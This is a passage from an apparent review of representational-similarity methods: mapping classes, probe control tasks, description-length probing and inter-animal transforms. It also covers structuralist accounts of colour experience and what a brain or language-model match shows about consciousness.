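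Williams and colleagues also explain why some scores depend on the direction of the comparison. Their distances are symmetric because every mapping in the class preserves distances and has an inverse in the class. Linear regression lacks this symmetry. For example, the hidden layer of the earlier network has two units for the hue circle and an extra unit that distinguishes red and green from yellow and blue. Regression from this layer predicts a two-unit hue circle perfectly. In the other direction, regression from the hue circle predicts two of the three units perfectly and the extra one not at all, for an average score of 0.67. A study that reports only the first direction would miss the extra unit and the distortion it causes in the distances.

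### Whether individual units matter

One-to-one matching works only if both systems have the same number of units. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, removed this restriction by letting each unit divide its match among several partners. If system X has Nₓ units and system Y has N_y, the method looks for a table P that maximises

Σ Pᵢⱼrᵢⱼ

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the responses of unit i in X and unit j in Y. No entry of P is negative, each row adds up to 1/Nₓ and each column to 1/N_y. Every unit therefore has to take part equally.

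Soft matching requires every unit in both networks to be matched, which keeps a wide network from scoring well just because it has many units. Suppose X has three units, Y has three units uncorrelated with those of X, and Z contains all six. If each unit in X and Y is matched to its best partner in Z, both networks match Z perfectly, although they have nothing in common with each other. Soft matching gives X and Z a score of 0.5, and Y and Z the same, because half of Z's units have no good partner.

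Khosla and Williams used the method to test whether networks trained separately develop similar individual units, or only similar geometry. They gradually rotated the responses of one image-recognition network and measured how well its units still matched another's. The match declined as the rotation increased, even when the two networks had different architectures or had learned from different sets of images. Measures such as RSA and CKA could not have detected this decline because rotation does not affect them. Khosla and Williams suggest that individual units matter because the nonlinear step in each layer acts on each unit separately.

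They then compared four networks with fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs. Linear regression ranked the networks similarly in three streams of visual cortex. Soft matching scored convolutional networks higher than transformers in the ventral stream, which supports object recognition, and all four networks matched that stream better than the other two streams.

Units matter in language models too, though less. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared 12 models with fMRI recordings of people reading sentences. For each voxel, they found the model unit that correlated best with it on some passages, then measured their correlation on other passages. They repeated this after randomly rotating the model's activity. The average correlation fell from 0.065 to 0.054 (about 17 per cent) in one experiment and from 0.071 to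 0.052 (about 27 per cent) in the other. It fell for all 12 models in both experiments.

The random rotation is an unusually clean control because it changes only the axes and preserves the number of units, the training and every distance between sentences. However, the result is small in absolute terms, since the correlation before rotation was 0.07, which accounts for about half a per cent of a voxel's variance. De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and it always matched better than the model's own axes. Most of the preference for particular axes seems to come from learning. In a set of smaller models, the gap between the original and rotated scores for two copies trained from different starting points was 0.003 before training and 0.014 afterwards.

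These findings concern unit-to-unit agreement, which similarity structure does not capture. Two systems can have identical dissimilarity matrices and completely different units, so a good unit-to-unit match adds evidence beyond an RSA score, but a poor match does not undermine the score.

### Why "linear" is the wrong dividing line

Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) argue in *Beyond linear regression* that the right limit on a mapping's complexity depends on what the researcher wants to know. They therefore disagree with most studies of the brain, which use linear mappings and treat anything nonlinear as too flexible.

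| Research goal | Appropriate limit on the mapping |
|---|---|
| Find out whether an area carries any information about a feature | None, provided that the test uses new data |
| Simulate experiments as accurately as possible | None |
| Compare rival sets of features | Tight enough that the mapping cannot turn one set into another |
| Interpret the weight of each feature | Linear, with few non-zero weights and features that have names |
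| Test whether two systems arrange stimuli alike | Whatever the hypothesis specifies |
| Estimate what another brain area could use | Few inputs, probably with some nonlinearity |

Researchers who claim to have found the hue circle in a brain area are testing how that area arranges stimuli. If they don't limit the complexity of the mapping, their result supports only the claim in the table's top row, that the area carries information about hue.

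Ivanova and colleagues give two examples of linear maps that are too permissive. In the first, a linear decoder reads out the orientation of lines from V1 voxels by using biases related to the voxels' positions in the visual field. The neurons that represent orientation are arranged on a much finer scale, so the decoder may be using information that no neuron uses. In the second, a common linear method models the slow rise and fall of blood oxygen after neural activity by fitting a separate weight for each time point, which requires many weights. A nonlinear curve with a shape taken from physiology needs only a few parameters and is more realistic.

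They recommend measuring the complexity of a mapping directly, and discuss three measures. The number of free parameters is the easiest to calculate, but it treats a mapping that uses five features out of 500 as no simpler than one that uses all 500. Description length is the amount of information needed to specify the mapping. By this measure the five-feature mapping is simpler, but the researcher must first decide how probable different mappings are. Sample complexity is the amount of data needed to reach a given accuracy, which researchers can estimate by fitting the mapping on larger and larger samples. It allows comparisons between very different kinds of mapping, but does not necessarily show how many different functions a class of mappings contains.

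Sample complexity, the number of examples needed to learn a map, distinguishes the two simplest hue systems well. Learning a linear map to the hue circle takes only three hues with the two untrained units but all eight with the single-hue units. Both maps are linear, but only the map from the untrained units depends on structure in the activity.

A larger mapping class does not always give higher scores either. In *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity*, Ciferri, Ferrante and Toschi (2026) tried to identify from fMRI recordings which picture, sentence or piece of music a person had seen or heard. They trained linear and nonlinear decoders with a contrastive objective, which favours predictions that lie closer to the correct item than to other items. They compared both with ridge regression, which is also linear but minimises the average error.

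| Items identified correctly | Chance | Ridge regression | Linear, contrastive | Nonlinear, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 20.9% |
| Sentences | 0.4% | 29.1% | 42.0% | 38.2% |
| Music | 1.7% | 22.7% | 33.1% | 25.4% |

The gap between the two linear methods was larger than the gap between the linear contrastive decoder and the nonlinear one. Part of the gap between the linear methods came from training the contrastive decoder on everyone's recordings together. When it was trained separately for each person, it scored only 18.8, 37.2 and 27.4 per cent. The nonlinear decoder scored higher than these separate linear decoders for pictures and sentences.

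The nonlinear class contains functions very close to every linear one, so the nonlinear decoder probably failed because it had too little data to find a good function. Ciferri and colleagues restrict their conclusion to fMRI data processed in the usual way, where averaging over space and time removes much of the nonlinearity. Their result supports linear maps as a practical choice for such recordings, but it is not evidence that the brain's code is linear or that a linear map is strict enough to test a similarity structure.

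### Control tasks for probes

Language model researchers have had a similar debate about probes. A probe may recover the grammar of a sentence from a network's activity because the network represents grammar, or because the probe itself learned the task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure the probe's own contribution.

They trained probes to give each word one of 45 labels, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word one random label wherever it appeared, so "dog" might count as a verb in every sentence. English grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorise a label for each word. It can apply these labels to new sentences because the same words recur, which it couldn't do if the labels were shuffled afresh for every example. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the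 accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on real grammar, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could memorise nearly any labelling. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, the most popular method for controlling such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

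A control task for hues would assign each hue a random place on the circle and keep it there in every scanning run. The eight single-hue units would pass the real and control tasks equally well, so their selectivity would be zero. The two untrained units would pass only the real task. The control would therefore show that a mapping from the single-hue units can fit arbitrary positions, which a test on new runs with the same hues would not reveal.

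Researchers have to choose which shortcut a control should reproduce. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by working out each state's position. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

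Selectivity is hard to interpret because a high score on the control task may reflect the network's activity as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through a prompt to the language model. It scored 74.5 per cent on the random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, but other tests had indicated the opposite. The study questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. If a network's activity identifies each word clearly, it already contains what a probe needs to look up the word's random label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of methods for studying the internal workings of AI systems, still presents selectivity as the standard baseline.

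### Measuring the effort a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to communicate the correct labels. Suppose Alice has a network's activity and the correct labels, and Bob has only the activity. Alice can send Bob the labels in fewer bits by using a probe that predicts them from the activity, but Bob must be able to use the same probe. The total therefore includes the bits needed to specify or learn the probe.

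They calculated this cost in two ways. In variational coding, the total is the number of bits needed for the probe's weights plus the number needed to correct its predictions. Weights that need less precision take fewer bits. In online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without a probe, then she and the receiver train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to compress the next block. They then train again on everything sent so far. A probe that learns the pattern from a few examples saves many bits on the rest.

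Each hue's label is one of eight places on the circle, so sending it without a probe takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Suppose the recordings contain no noise. With the two untrained units, Alice sends the first three labels in 9 bits, and the other five take almost no more because the probe can predict them. With the single-hue units, the probe learns nothing about hues outside its training data, so all eight labels take 3 bits each, 24 in total. Both probes would be perfectly accurate after training on all eight hues, but their code lengths differ because only the two untrained units encode the order of the hues.

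Voita and Titov applied the method to the grammar task and language model, ELMo, that Hewitt and Liang had used. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and the table gives the variational code lengths.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Thousands of bits, real labels | Thousands of bits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
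| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

In layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, so its selectivity was negative. But the real labels were much easier to learn from that layer, as measured by code length. Online coding gave similar results, and code lengths changed less than accuracies when the researchers varied the size of the probe.

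Selectivity and description length can still give different answers about which layer represents grammar better. Hewitt and Liang found higher selectivity in layer 2 than in layer 1 (31.4 against 26.0 for a linear probe), but the real labels take fewer bits to encode from layer 1. Selectivity is higher in layer 2 because words are harder to memorise from it, while the description length of the real labels doesn't depend on a control task. Researchers still use description length, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), but it measures how easily a probe can learn a structure and doesn't show that the network uses it.

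### Information and arrangement

Pimentel and colleagues reject any limit on probe complexity in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a network's activity and a property, which is how much knowing the activity reduces uncertainty about the property. A weak probe underestimates this quantity, so they recommend using the best probe researchers can build.

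Under this definition, a network's activity cannot contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does, because the network computes its activity from the sentence. If the network loses no information, the activity contains exactly as much. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the language models ELMo and BERT contain the same amount of information about a linguistic property as the original text, and they question whether probing for such properties is well grounded.

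The single-hue units and the two untrained units carry the same information about hue because both identify each hue exactly, so an unlimited probe would find the circle in both. But a similarity structure describes how a system arranges its responses, and two systems with the same information can arrange it differently. Researchers need a limited mapping to test the arrangement, and they should not describe the result as the amount of information present.

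Probes of unlimited complexity remain useful for brain recordings when the question is whether the recordings contain a piece of information at all, because the brain area may have discarded it or the scanner may have failed to record it. Ivanova and colleagues mention the discovery that V1 carries information about scenes that people only imagine, which would have been informative with any kind of decoder.

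### The class that maps one brain to another

Limits based on parameters or bits do not show how much two systems normally differ. The number of neurons in the human cortex can vary by up to a factor of two between people, so one-to-one matching cannot work even between healthy human brains. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Imran Thobani and colleagues propose using the variation between brains to set the limit. They define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between members of a population as accurately as possible. Researchers would use this class to map responses from a network to a brain and from the brain to the network, as they would between two brains.

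They first tried the idea on artificial networks with the same design, trained from different starting points. In the middle layers, linear regression predicted one network's responses from another's only moderately well, but the inputs to each layer's nonlinear step were almost linearly related across networks. So the researchers built a mapping that reverses the nonlinear step, applies a linear map, and then reapplies the nonlinear step. It predicted responses much better than linear regression. A flexible seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns did not do substantially better, so the simpler mapping was probably close to the best possible.

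The two sets of four neurons whose preferred hues differed by a 45-degree rotation show why this can work. No linear map exactly converts one set's responses to the eight hues into the other's. But a linear map can recover cos θ and sin θ from the first set. Taking a weighted sum of these and setting it to zero if it is negative then gives each response in the other set exactly.

Thobani and colleagues also measured whether a mapping class could tell layers or brain areas apart. For each set of responses, let a be its average dissimilarity to the same area in other individuals and b its average dissimilarity to different areas. The score is

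s = (b − a)/max(a, b)

The following invented values show how both kinds of error lower this score.

| Mapping class | a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Suitable | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Too loose | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

If the class of allowed mappings is too strict, one person's V1 looks almost as different from another person's V1 as from any other area, and if it is too loose, different areas begin to look the same. In the simulated networks, soft matching was too strict and the seven-layer network was too loose. The mapping that included the nonlinear step scored highest.

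Recordings from 31 mice that watched 118 visual stimuli gave a similar ranking. For human fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs, ridge regression did best, and adding a nonlinear step did not help noticeably. Soft matching was the least accurate method in both species. Methods that forced most of the weights to zero also did worse than ridge regression in people, so even a mapping slightly stricter than ridge regression can be too strict for such data.

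Mapping in both directions separated some models that mapping in one direction could not. Some networks trained to place units with similar responses near each other had predicted visual cortex about as well as ordinary networks when researchers mapped from network to brain. Mapping from brain to network separated them clearly and favoured networks with a moderate version of this constraint. However, the difference may partly reflect what the scanner can detect, because a recording that misses some neurons cannot predict every unit in a network. Thobani and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

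### Where there is no second brain of the same kind

The proposal settles the dispute over whether to use strict mappings that identify mechanisms or flexible ones that predict well, since the same mapping did both in all three populations. It also lets researchers choose a mapping class by measurement rather than taste.

The measured class of mappings still depends on the recording method. The mouse and human results differ, and Thobani and colleagues suspect that fMRI is too coarse to show the effect of the nonlinear step. They could not test a very flexible mapping on the human data, because 1,000 photographs were too few to train one. The class they found for people is therefore the best of a few candidates for one kind of scan. Even if linear maps are the right class for comparing two brains, they still give spurious fits when voxels outnumber stimuli. The brain responses of two people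 who look at the same photographs also share the structure of those photographs, so a network could pass the comparison by inheriting that structure.

Choosing the population also requires judging which people are alike. Kawakita and colleagues found that people with red–green colour blindness and people with typical colour vision rate the similarity of colours differently. If a population contained both groups, a researcher might need a looser class of mappings between their colour areas, and could then miss the difference they wanted to detect.

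Researchers can create a population of artificial networks by training copies of one network from different starting points. But Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether such copies vary as brains do, and training several copies of a very large model would be expensive. Researchers must also decide whether the population includes networks that have another architecture or learned from other data. Each decision changes the class and therefore what counts as a match.

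The proposal is least helpful when the target is a quality space. A quality space comes from people's judgements, so the comparison is between a brain area and a table of ratings, and comparing one brain with another cannot show which functions should map the area to the ratings. Fitting the mapping in some people and testing it in others does not solve this problem, because the eight single-hue units would pass that test too.

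The class of mappings between brains still limits what a quality space could match. If people's colour areas differed only by a rotation, the distances between responses to hues would be the same in everyone, and a single quality space could match them all. If aligning their brains required stretching some directions and shrinking others, the distances would differ from person to person, even among people who judged colours alike. The human results favour ridge regression, which allows such stretching, over soft matching, but the stretching could reflect either real differences between brains or the way each scan divides the cortex into voxels.

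## What a controlled match shows about sensory qualities

Suppose an area of visual cortex passes every control. Its responses match the hue circle, the mapping correctly places hues left out of the fit, and the match is closer than the match for the light itself or for an untrained network. The area then has a similarity structure like the one in people's judgements. This is evidence about how red looks only if we accept a theory that links the structure of brain activity to the structure of experience.

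### The structural similarity constraint

Researchers who study consciousness look for its neural correlates, the brain states that suffice for a particular experience. Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, point out that many brain events accompany an experience without underlying it. Some come before or after it, some are side effects of the same cause, and some correlate with it by chance. They want a way to separate these statistical correlates from the events that underlie the experience.

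Structuralists expect the brain activity underlying colour experience to preserve the similarities among colours. This expectation leads to the structural similarity constraint, under which the neural basis of a range of experiences must share the structure of that range. A brain area that lacks the structure therefore cannot be the basis.

Fink and colleagues define preservation through a homomorphism, a mapping between two sets in which related members of one set always have related counterparts in the other. They expect such a mapping from neural states to experiences, where several neural states sometimes lead to the same experience. This allows a person to keep seeing colours as before after some neurons die, and allows the brain to have structure with no counterpart in experience.

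On this view, nobody can find the neural correlate of one shade by itself. Researchers first have to map all the colours a person can experience and then find the neural system whose states correspond to them. Fink and colleagues also infer that people with red–green colour blindness experience every colour differently from other people, because their whole colour space has a different structure.

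Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism. A philosophical agenda for a structuralist neuroscience of consciousness*, looks for the matching structures in self-organising neural maps. He also uses structuralism to reject inverted qualia, the scenario in which one person's experience of red is like another's experience of green although both make the same comparisons among colours. If the relations among colour experiences determine their quality, two people with the same relations cannot differ in this way.

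The main example in Fink and colleagues' paper is a 2009 experiment by Brouwer and Heeger, who recorded fMRI responses to eight colours of equal lightness, evenly spaced around a ring in the LAB colour space. They plotted each visual area's responses along the two directions in which the responses varied most. The eight colours formed a closed loop in V4 but not in V1, although they were easier to decode from V1. Fink and colleagues conclude that V4 is the best current candidate for the basis of colour experience, and that V1 probably processes colour at an earlier stage.

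The example shows why the constraint requires more than information about colour. The plot used no weights fitted to the hue circle, so the loop in V4 did not come from a flexible mapping. But V1 may contain a fainter circle that would appear only with a fitted mapping, so whether V1 fails the constraint depends partly on which mappings the researcher allows.

### How many areas would pass

Fink and colleagues accept that several areas might match a quality space equally well, and that the constraint could not then distinguish between them. They also accept that a very simple structure, such as the contrast between hunger and fullness, might turn up anywhere in the brain. They expect this to be less of a problem for colour, because its full space is complex and asymmetrical, so few unrelated areas should share its structure.

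The eight colours in the experiment, however, formed a symmetrical ring, and the light reaching the eye already had much of that structure. In LAB, colours of equal lightness differ in only two measured quantities of light, and each of the ring's two coordinates rises or falls steadily with one of them. The signals of the eye's three receptor types are weighted sums of these two quantities and a third that stays constant. The receptor signals therefore form a distorted closed loop with the eight colours in the right order, so the retina would pass a test that required only a closed loop.

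A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 20 areas respond to colour, exactly one of them underlies colour experience, and that one is certain to pass the test. If each of the others passes with probability f, and all 20 were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that a passing area is the right one is

1/(1 + 19f)

| Probability that a wrong area passes (f) | Expected number of wrong areas that pass | Probability that a passing area is the right one |
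|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 9.5 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 19 | 0.05 |

If the wrong areas arranged the eight hues at random, only one in 2,520 would have the right order around the loop, and a match would be very strong evidence. If the researcher fitted a linear map to areas with enough voxels and tested it on the same hues, every area would pass, so f, the share of wrong areas that match, would be 1. Testing on held-out hues prevents this, but it doesn't lower f for areas that inherit the loop from the eye. Even random weights roughly preserve the similarities among inputs, so f could be high among areas that receive colour signals, whether or not they have learned anything about colour.

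The constraint is more useful for ruling out brain areas than for singling one out, since an area without the structure fails the constraint no matter how many other areas have it. But an area may appear to lack the structure because of how it was measured. Fink and colleagues note that a scan may miss structure in the responses of individual neurons, and that better methods may reverse earlier exclusions.

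Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, questions the assumption behind the constraint. The brain has far more states and relations than experience does, so a homomorphism from brain to experience would have to skip some of them. If it may skip both states and relations, such a mapping always exists, and claiming that there is one is uninformative. Kleiner prefers a mapping from experience to brain, which gives every experience a neural counterpart and requires those counterparts to have the full structure of the experiences. In practice, a match can be uninformative for a similar reason when researchers choose voxels and distance measures after seeing which ones produce it.

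Even a mapping that avoids this problem may not explain much. Kleiner argues that brain activity might determine the structure of experience without resembling it, just as a computer game's code determines the scene on the screen without sharing its structure. He concludes that structural resemblance needs its own justification.

### Structure that the brain uses

Paßler and Doerig accept a close match as a helpful indication, but argue that an area's structure must also shape behaviour. They start from the structuralist assumption that neural structure mirrors the structure of experience. Researchers know the structure of experience only through what people report, so they must also assume that reports normally reflect it. Neural structure can explain why reports reflect experience only if it influences them in a way that preserves the similarities. Otherwise the reports could change while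 the supposed basis of experience stayed the same.

Paßler and Doerig borrow an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant's trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The resemblance is an accident, because nothing about Churchill affected the ant. Matches in the brain can be accidental too, and Paßler and Doerig use four criteria to exclude the accidental ones.

**Sensitivity** requires that changes in the structure affect later processing. Neurons in early visual cortex lie in an order that reflects the layout of the visual field. But moving a neuron while keeping its connections intact would not change how later neurons respond, so physical layout does not meet this requirement.

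**Organisation** requires small changes in the structure to have small effects and large changes to have large ones. A signal lantern that shone more brightly for a larger army would have this property. Paul Revere's signal in the American Revolution, one lantern for an attack by land and two for an attack by sea, did not, because the two numbers could have been swapped. Paßler and Doerig use this criterion against integrated information theory, which identifies experience with a system's whole structure of causes and effects. Silencing already inactive neurons changes that structure without changing what a person reports.

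**Exploitation** requires later processing to use the relations between signals. The number of wiggles in a honeybee's dance corresponds to the distance of the nectar, but bees do not compare dances to judge how far apart two sources are. Similarly, if later neurons passed on only the strongest signal from a colour area, they would discard the similarities between its signals, and orange would become as different from red as from blue. Zaidi and Conway proposed such a read-out for colour in 2019, so the loop in V4 may play no part in people's judgements.

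Contextualisation requires researchers to include the surrounding processing, because the same arrangement can represent different things. Colours vary from red to green and from blue to yellow, and emotions vary from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited. Both spaces have two dimensions with opposite ends, so researchers have to use an arrangement's connections to the eye or to emotional judgement to tell which one it represents.

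### Two colour systems under the four criteria

The eight single-hue units and the two untrained units show what these criteria add. Both groups can pass Sensitivity if later neurons receive their signals.

The two systems differ on Organisation. In the eight-unit system, replacing one hue's pattern with any other changes the activity by the same amount, 1.41. If a later stage converts the patterns into positions on a hue circle of radius 1, that change moves the output by 0.77 for a neighbouring hue and by 2 for the opposite hue, so the system fails. In the two-unit system, the output of the corresponding stage always moves by 0.82 to 1.41 times the change in activity, so the system passes.

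Recording either system's activity cannot show whether its similarity structure is exploited, because that depends on what happens after the recorded area. An experimenter could find out by silencing units. With the second of the two untrained units silenced, the first would still respond with cos θ, which is the same for hues at 45 and 315 degrees, at 90 and 270, and at 135 and 225. If a person's judgements relied on this area, these pairs would become indistinguishable and the hue circle would flatten into a line. If the judgements did not change, they would have to rely on something else. Silencing one of the eight single-hue units would remove only that unit's hue and leave the similarities among the other seven unchanged.

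These predictions are much more specific than a similarity score. Fleming and Shea also recommend silencing or stimulating brain areas, because theories of consciousness that place the basis of experience in different areas can all accommodate a quality space but predict different results from these experiments.

The eight-unit system also poses a difficulty for Paßler and Doerig. The later stage that turns its patterns into a hue circle would let a person rate similarities perfectly, even though the units fail Organisation. The similarities would lie in the connections and appear in the activity only one stage later. Those connections would do the same job as the linear map a researcher fits to the units, so a fitted map that is an artefact in one brain could describe the wiring of another. Exploitation thus suggests defining the mapping class as the mappings that later areas actually apply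 to the activity.

The criteria are good at excluding structure that plays no role, but probably less good at identifying where experience occurs along the path from eye to hand. The receptors' signals contain the loop and affect all later processing. If someone arranges coloured chips in a ring, the areas controlling the hand also contain a ring-shaped pattern that systematically affects the person's behaviour. Contextualisation might exclude those areas because their dimensions represent hand positions, but the researcher must know what each area's dimensions represent.

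Contextualisation also weakens the structuralist claim. If colour and emotion could have identical similarity structures, similarity relations within each range of experiences would not distinguish them. Structuralists would have to add relations between the two ranges or, as Paßler and Doerig do, the connections of the neural system.

### A stricter definition of phenomenal structure

Structuralists must also answer Newman's objection that any large enough collection has any given structure under some relation. In his paper on the Newman problem, Kleiner replies that the objection depends on a weak definition of what it means for experience to have a structure. On the usual definition, the members of the structure must be qualities that someone experiences, and some relation of the right form must exist among them. Such a relation always exists.

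Kleiner also requires that the relation correspond to an experienced property, such as the experience of two colours as similar. This property must persist through exactly those changes of experience that preserve the relation. He finds it too weak to require only that such a property exists, or that it involves the same number of qualities as the relation.

Suppose someone sees red beside yellow, which are neighbours in Ekman's ring of four hues, and experiences them as close. That experience should remain if the colours change to yellow and green, which are also neighbours, and disappear if they change to red and green, which are opposites. In a scrambled ring where yellow's neighbours are red and indigo, changing the colours from red and yellow to indigo and yellow preserves the scrambled relation, but the experience of closeness disappears. The scrambled ring is therefore not a structure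 of this person's experience, unless some other experienced property varies with the scrambled relation.

This is a good answer to Newman, but it does not help an experimenter who has only brain recordings and a fitted map. To apply the definition, she would need to know that the activity patterns correspond to experienced qualities and whether the experience of similarity persists when they change, and she cannot learn either from the recordings.

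Kleiner also offers a general version of the definition that applies outside consciousness, with a property of the world in place of an experienced one. The two untrained units satisfy it for the relation of being neighbours on the hue circle, with closeness of activity as the property, because neighbouring hues always produce patterns less than 0.95 apart and all other pairs are at least 1 apart. Closeness of activity cannot identify neighbours in the eight-unit system, where all patterns are equally far apart. The experimenter could instead use closeness after the fitted map, but other maps would provide such a property for every scrambled order of the hues.

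She therefore needs a rule about which properties count. She could fix the distance measure in advance, as RSA does, or require the property to affect later processing, as Paßler and Doerig do. Kleiner defines what a claim about the structure of experience means, while these rules test whether a neural match is more than a product of the fit. The two untrained units satisfy Kleiner's definition and also pass the test with a fixed distance measure, so neither detects inherited structure.

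A further problem is that a ring of eight evenly spaced hues has 16 symmetries, so no hue's position distinguishes it from the others. In *Towards a structural turn*, Kleiner points out that structuralism requires a structure without symmetries, in which every quality has a unique place. A match to the eight-hue ring could not rule out that a person's experiences were a mirror image of everyone else's, since that person would give the same similarity ratings. To test structuralism, researchers therefore need colours that reveal the irregularities of the full colour space.

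Kleiner's answer to Newman works only for relations that have some symmetry. He proves that a relation preserved by no change of experience cannot correspond to any experienced property in the way he requires. A structuralist who accepts his definition must therefore combine several relations, each with some symmetry, to give every colour a unique place.

### Reports as stand-ins for experience

Quality spaces come from behaviour, so Paßler and Doerig describe researchers as mapping the brain to behaviour, with the quality space as a proxy for the structure of experience. They consider this proxy reasonable under normal conditions, but not when, for example, someone pressures a person to answer in a certain way. Patients who are conscious but cannot move may be unable to report anything, although their experience still has a structure.

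Research on smell shows how a method can influence the similarity space it produces. Around 1916 Hans Henning arranged odours in a prism with six primary odours at its corners. He chose the six partly from descriptions that he and two collaborators gave during a walk through a botanical garden. He then asked people to put unlabelled odours in order of similarity and interpreted the results as transitions between the primaries. In 1927 Dimmick criticised him for not testing statistically whether there were six, and researchers still disagree about the number of dimensions. If activity in a brain area had matched Henning's prism, the match might have reflected his assumptions more than how people experience smell.

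Colour is much better studied, but Fink and colleagues acknowledge that different methods give slightly different colour spaces, and nobody knows which one is right. Whether an area counts as a neural correlate could therefore depend on the method. They suggest that the features every method finds may be the real structure of experience, but they also consider that there may be no single structure to find.

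Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), who work on integrated information theory, object in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* that even an accurate similarity structure leaves something out, because they think each experience has a structure of its own, apart from its relations to other experiences. They think two experiences must have matching similarity relations to be the same, but that a match is not direct evidence that they are. They would rather begin with introspection, but they admit that it is very hard to break down an experience such as the redness of red this way, and they recommend similarity ratings as a supplement.

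*Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* argues that older methods study the behavioural or functional correlates of experience instead of its character. Similarity ratings are more informative than a report of having seen something, but they are still behaviour. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* accepts that researchers cannot obtain the structure of experience without some first-person access, "however indirect or messy".

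Quality spaces are useful even though they rely on reports, because most research on perception also assumes that people can normally tell how things look to them. But this reliance limits what a controlled match can show. A match shows that an area has the structure of people's judgements, and an experiment that silences the area can show whether the judgements depend on it. A researcher who concludes that the area has the structure of people's experience also has to assume that their judgements reflect that experience, and to conclude that the structure is all there is to the experience, she has to accept structuralism as well. Kob (2023), in *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, defends the method separately from the philosophy, so a researcher who believes that redness is more than a position in a colour space can still use similarity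 structures to study the brain.

### Systems other than humans

With humans, researchers can partly avoid Newman's objection by using shared language to point to the experiences they mean. Kleiner argues that this does not work for non-human systems, because animals have no suitable language and large language models do not use language as people do. A theory that covers such systems has to describe the structure abstractly, and under the usual definition the description then carries almost no information. Integrated information theory, for instance, calculates a mathematical structure for any system but does not specify which experiences the structure's parts correspond to.

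Kleiner's stricter definition would give such a theory's claims content, but it would not make a match evidence of experience. The definition applies only if the members of the structure are already qualities the system experiences. A researcher who finds the human colour space in a network's activity has found a similarity structure among its responses to colours, and the definition leaves open whether those responses are experiences.

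A match in an artificial network can help to explain the network's colour judgements, particularly if changing the network's activity changes the judgements in the predicted way. Inferring experience from human judgements, however, depends on the assumption that reports normally reflect experience. That assumption is much less justified for a language model, because the model learned from text that people wrote about colours. GPT-4 could have produced its human-like colour ratings from such text and the colour codes in its prompts, whether or not it experienced anything.
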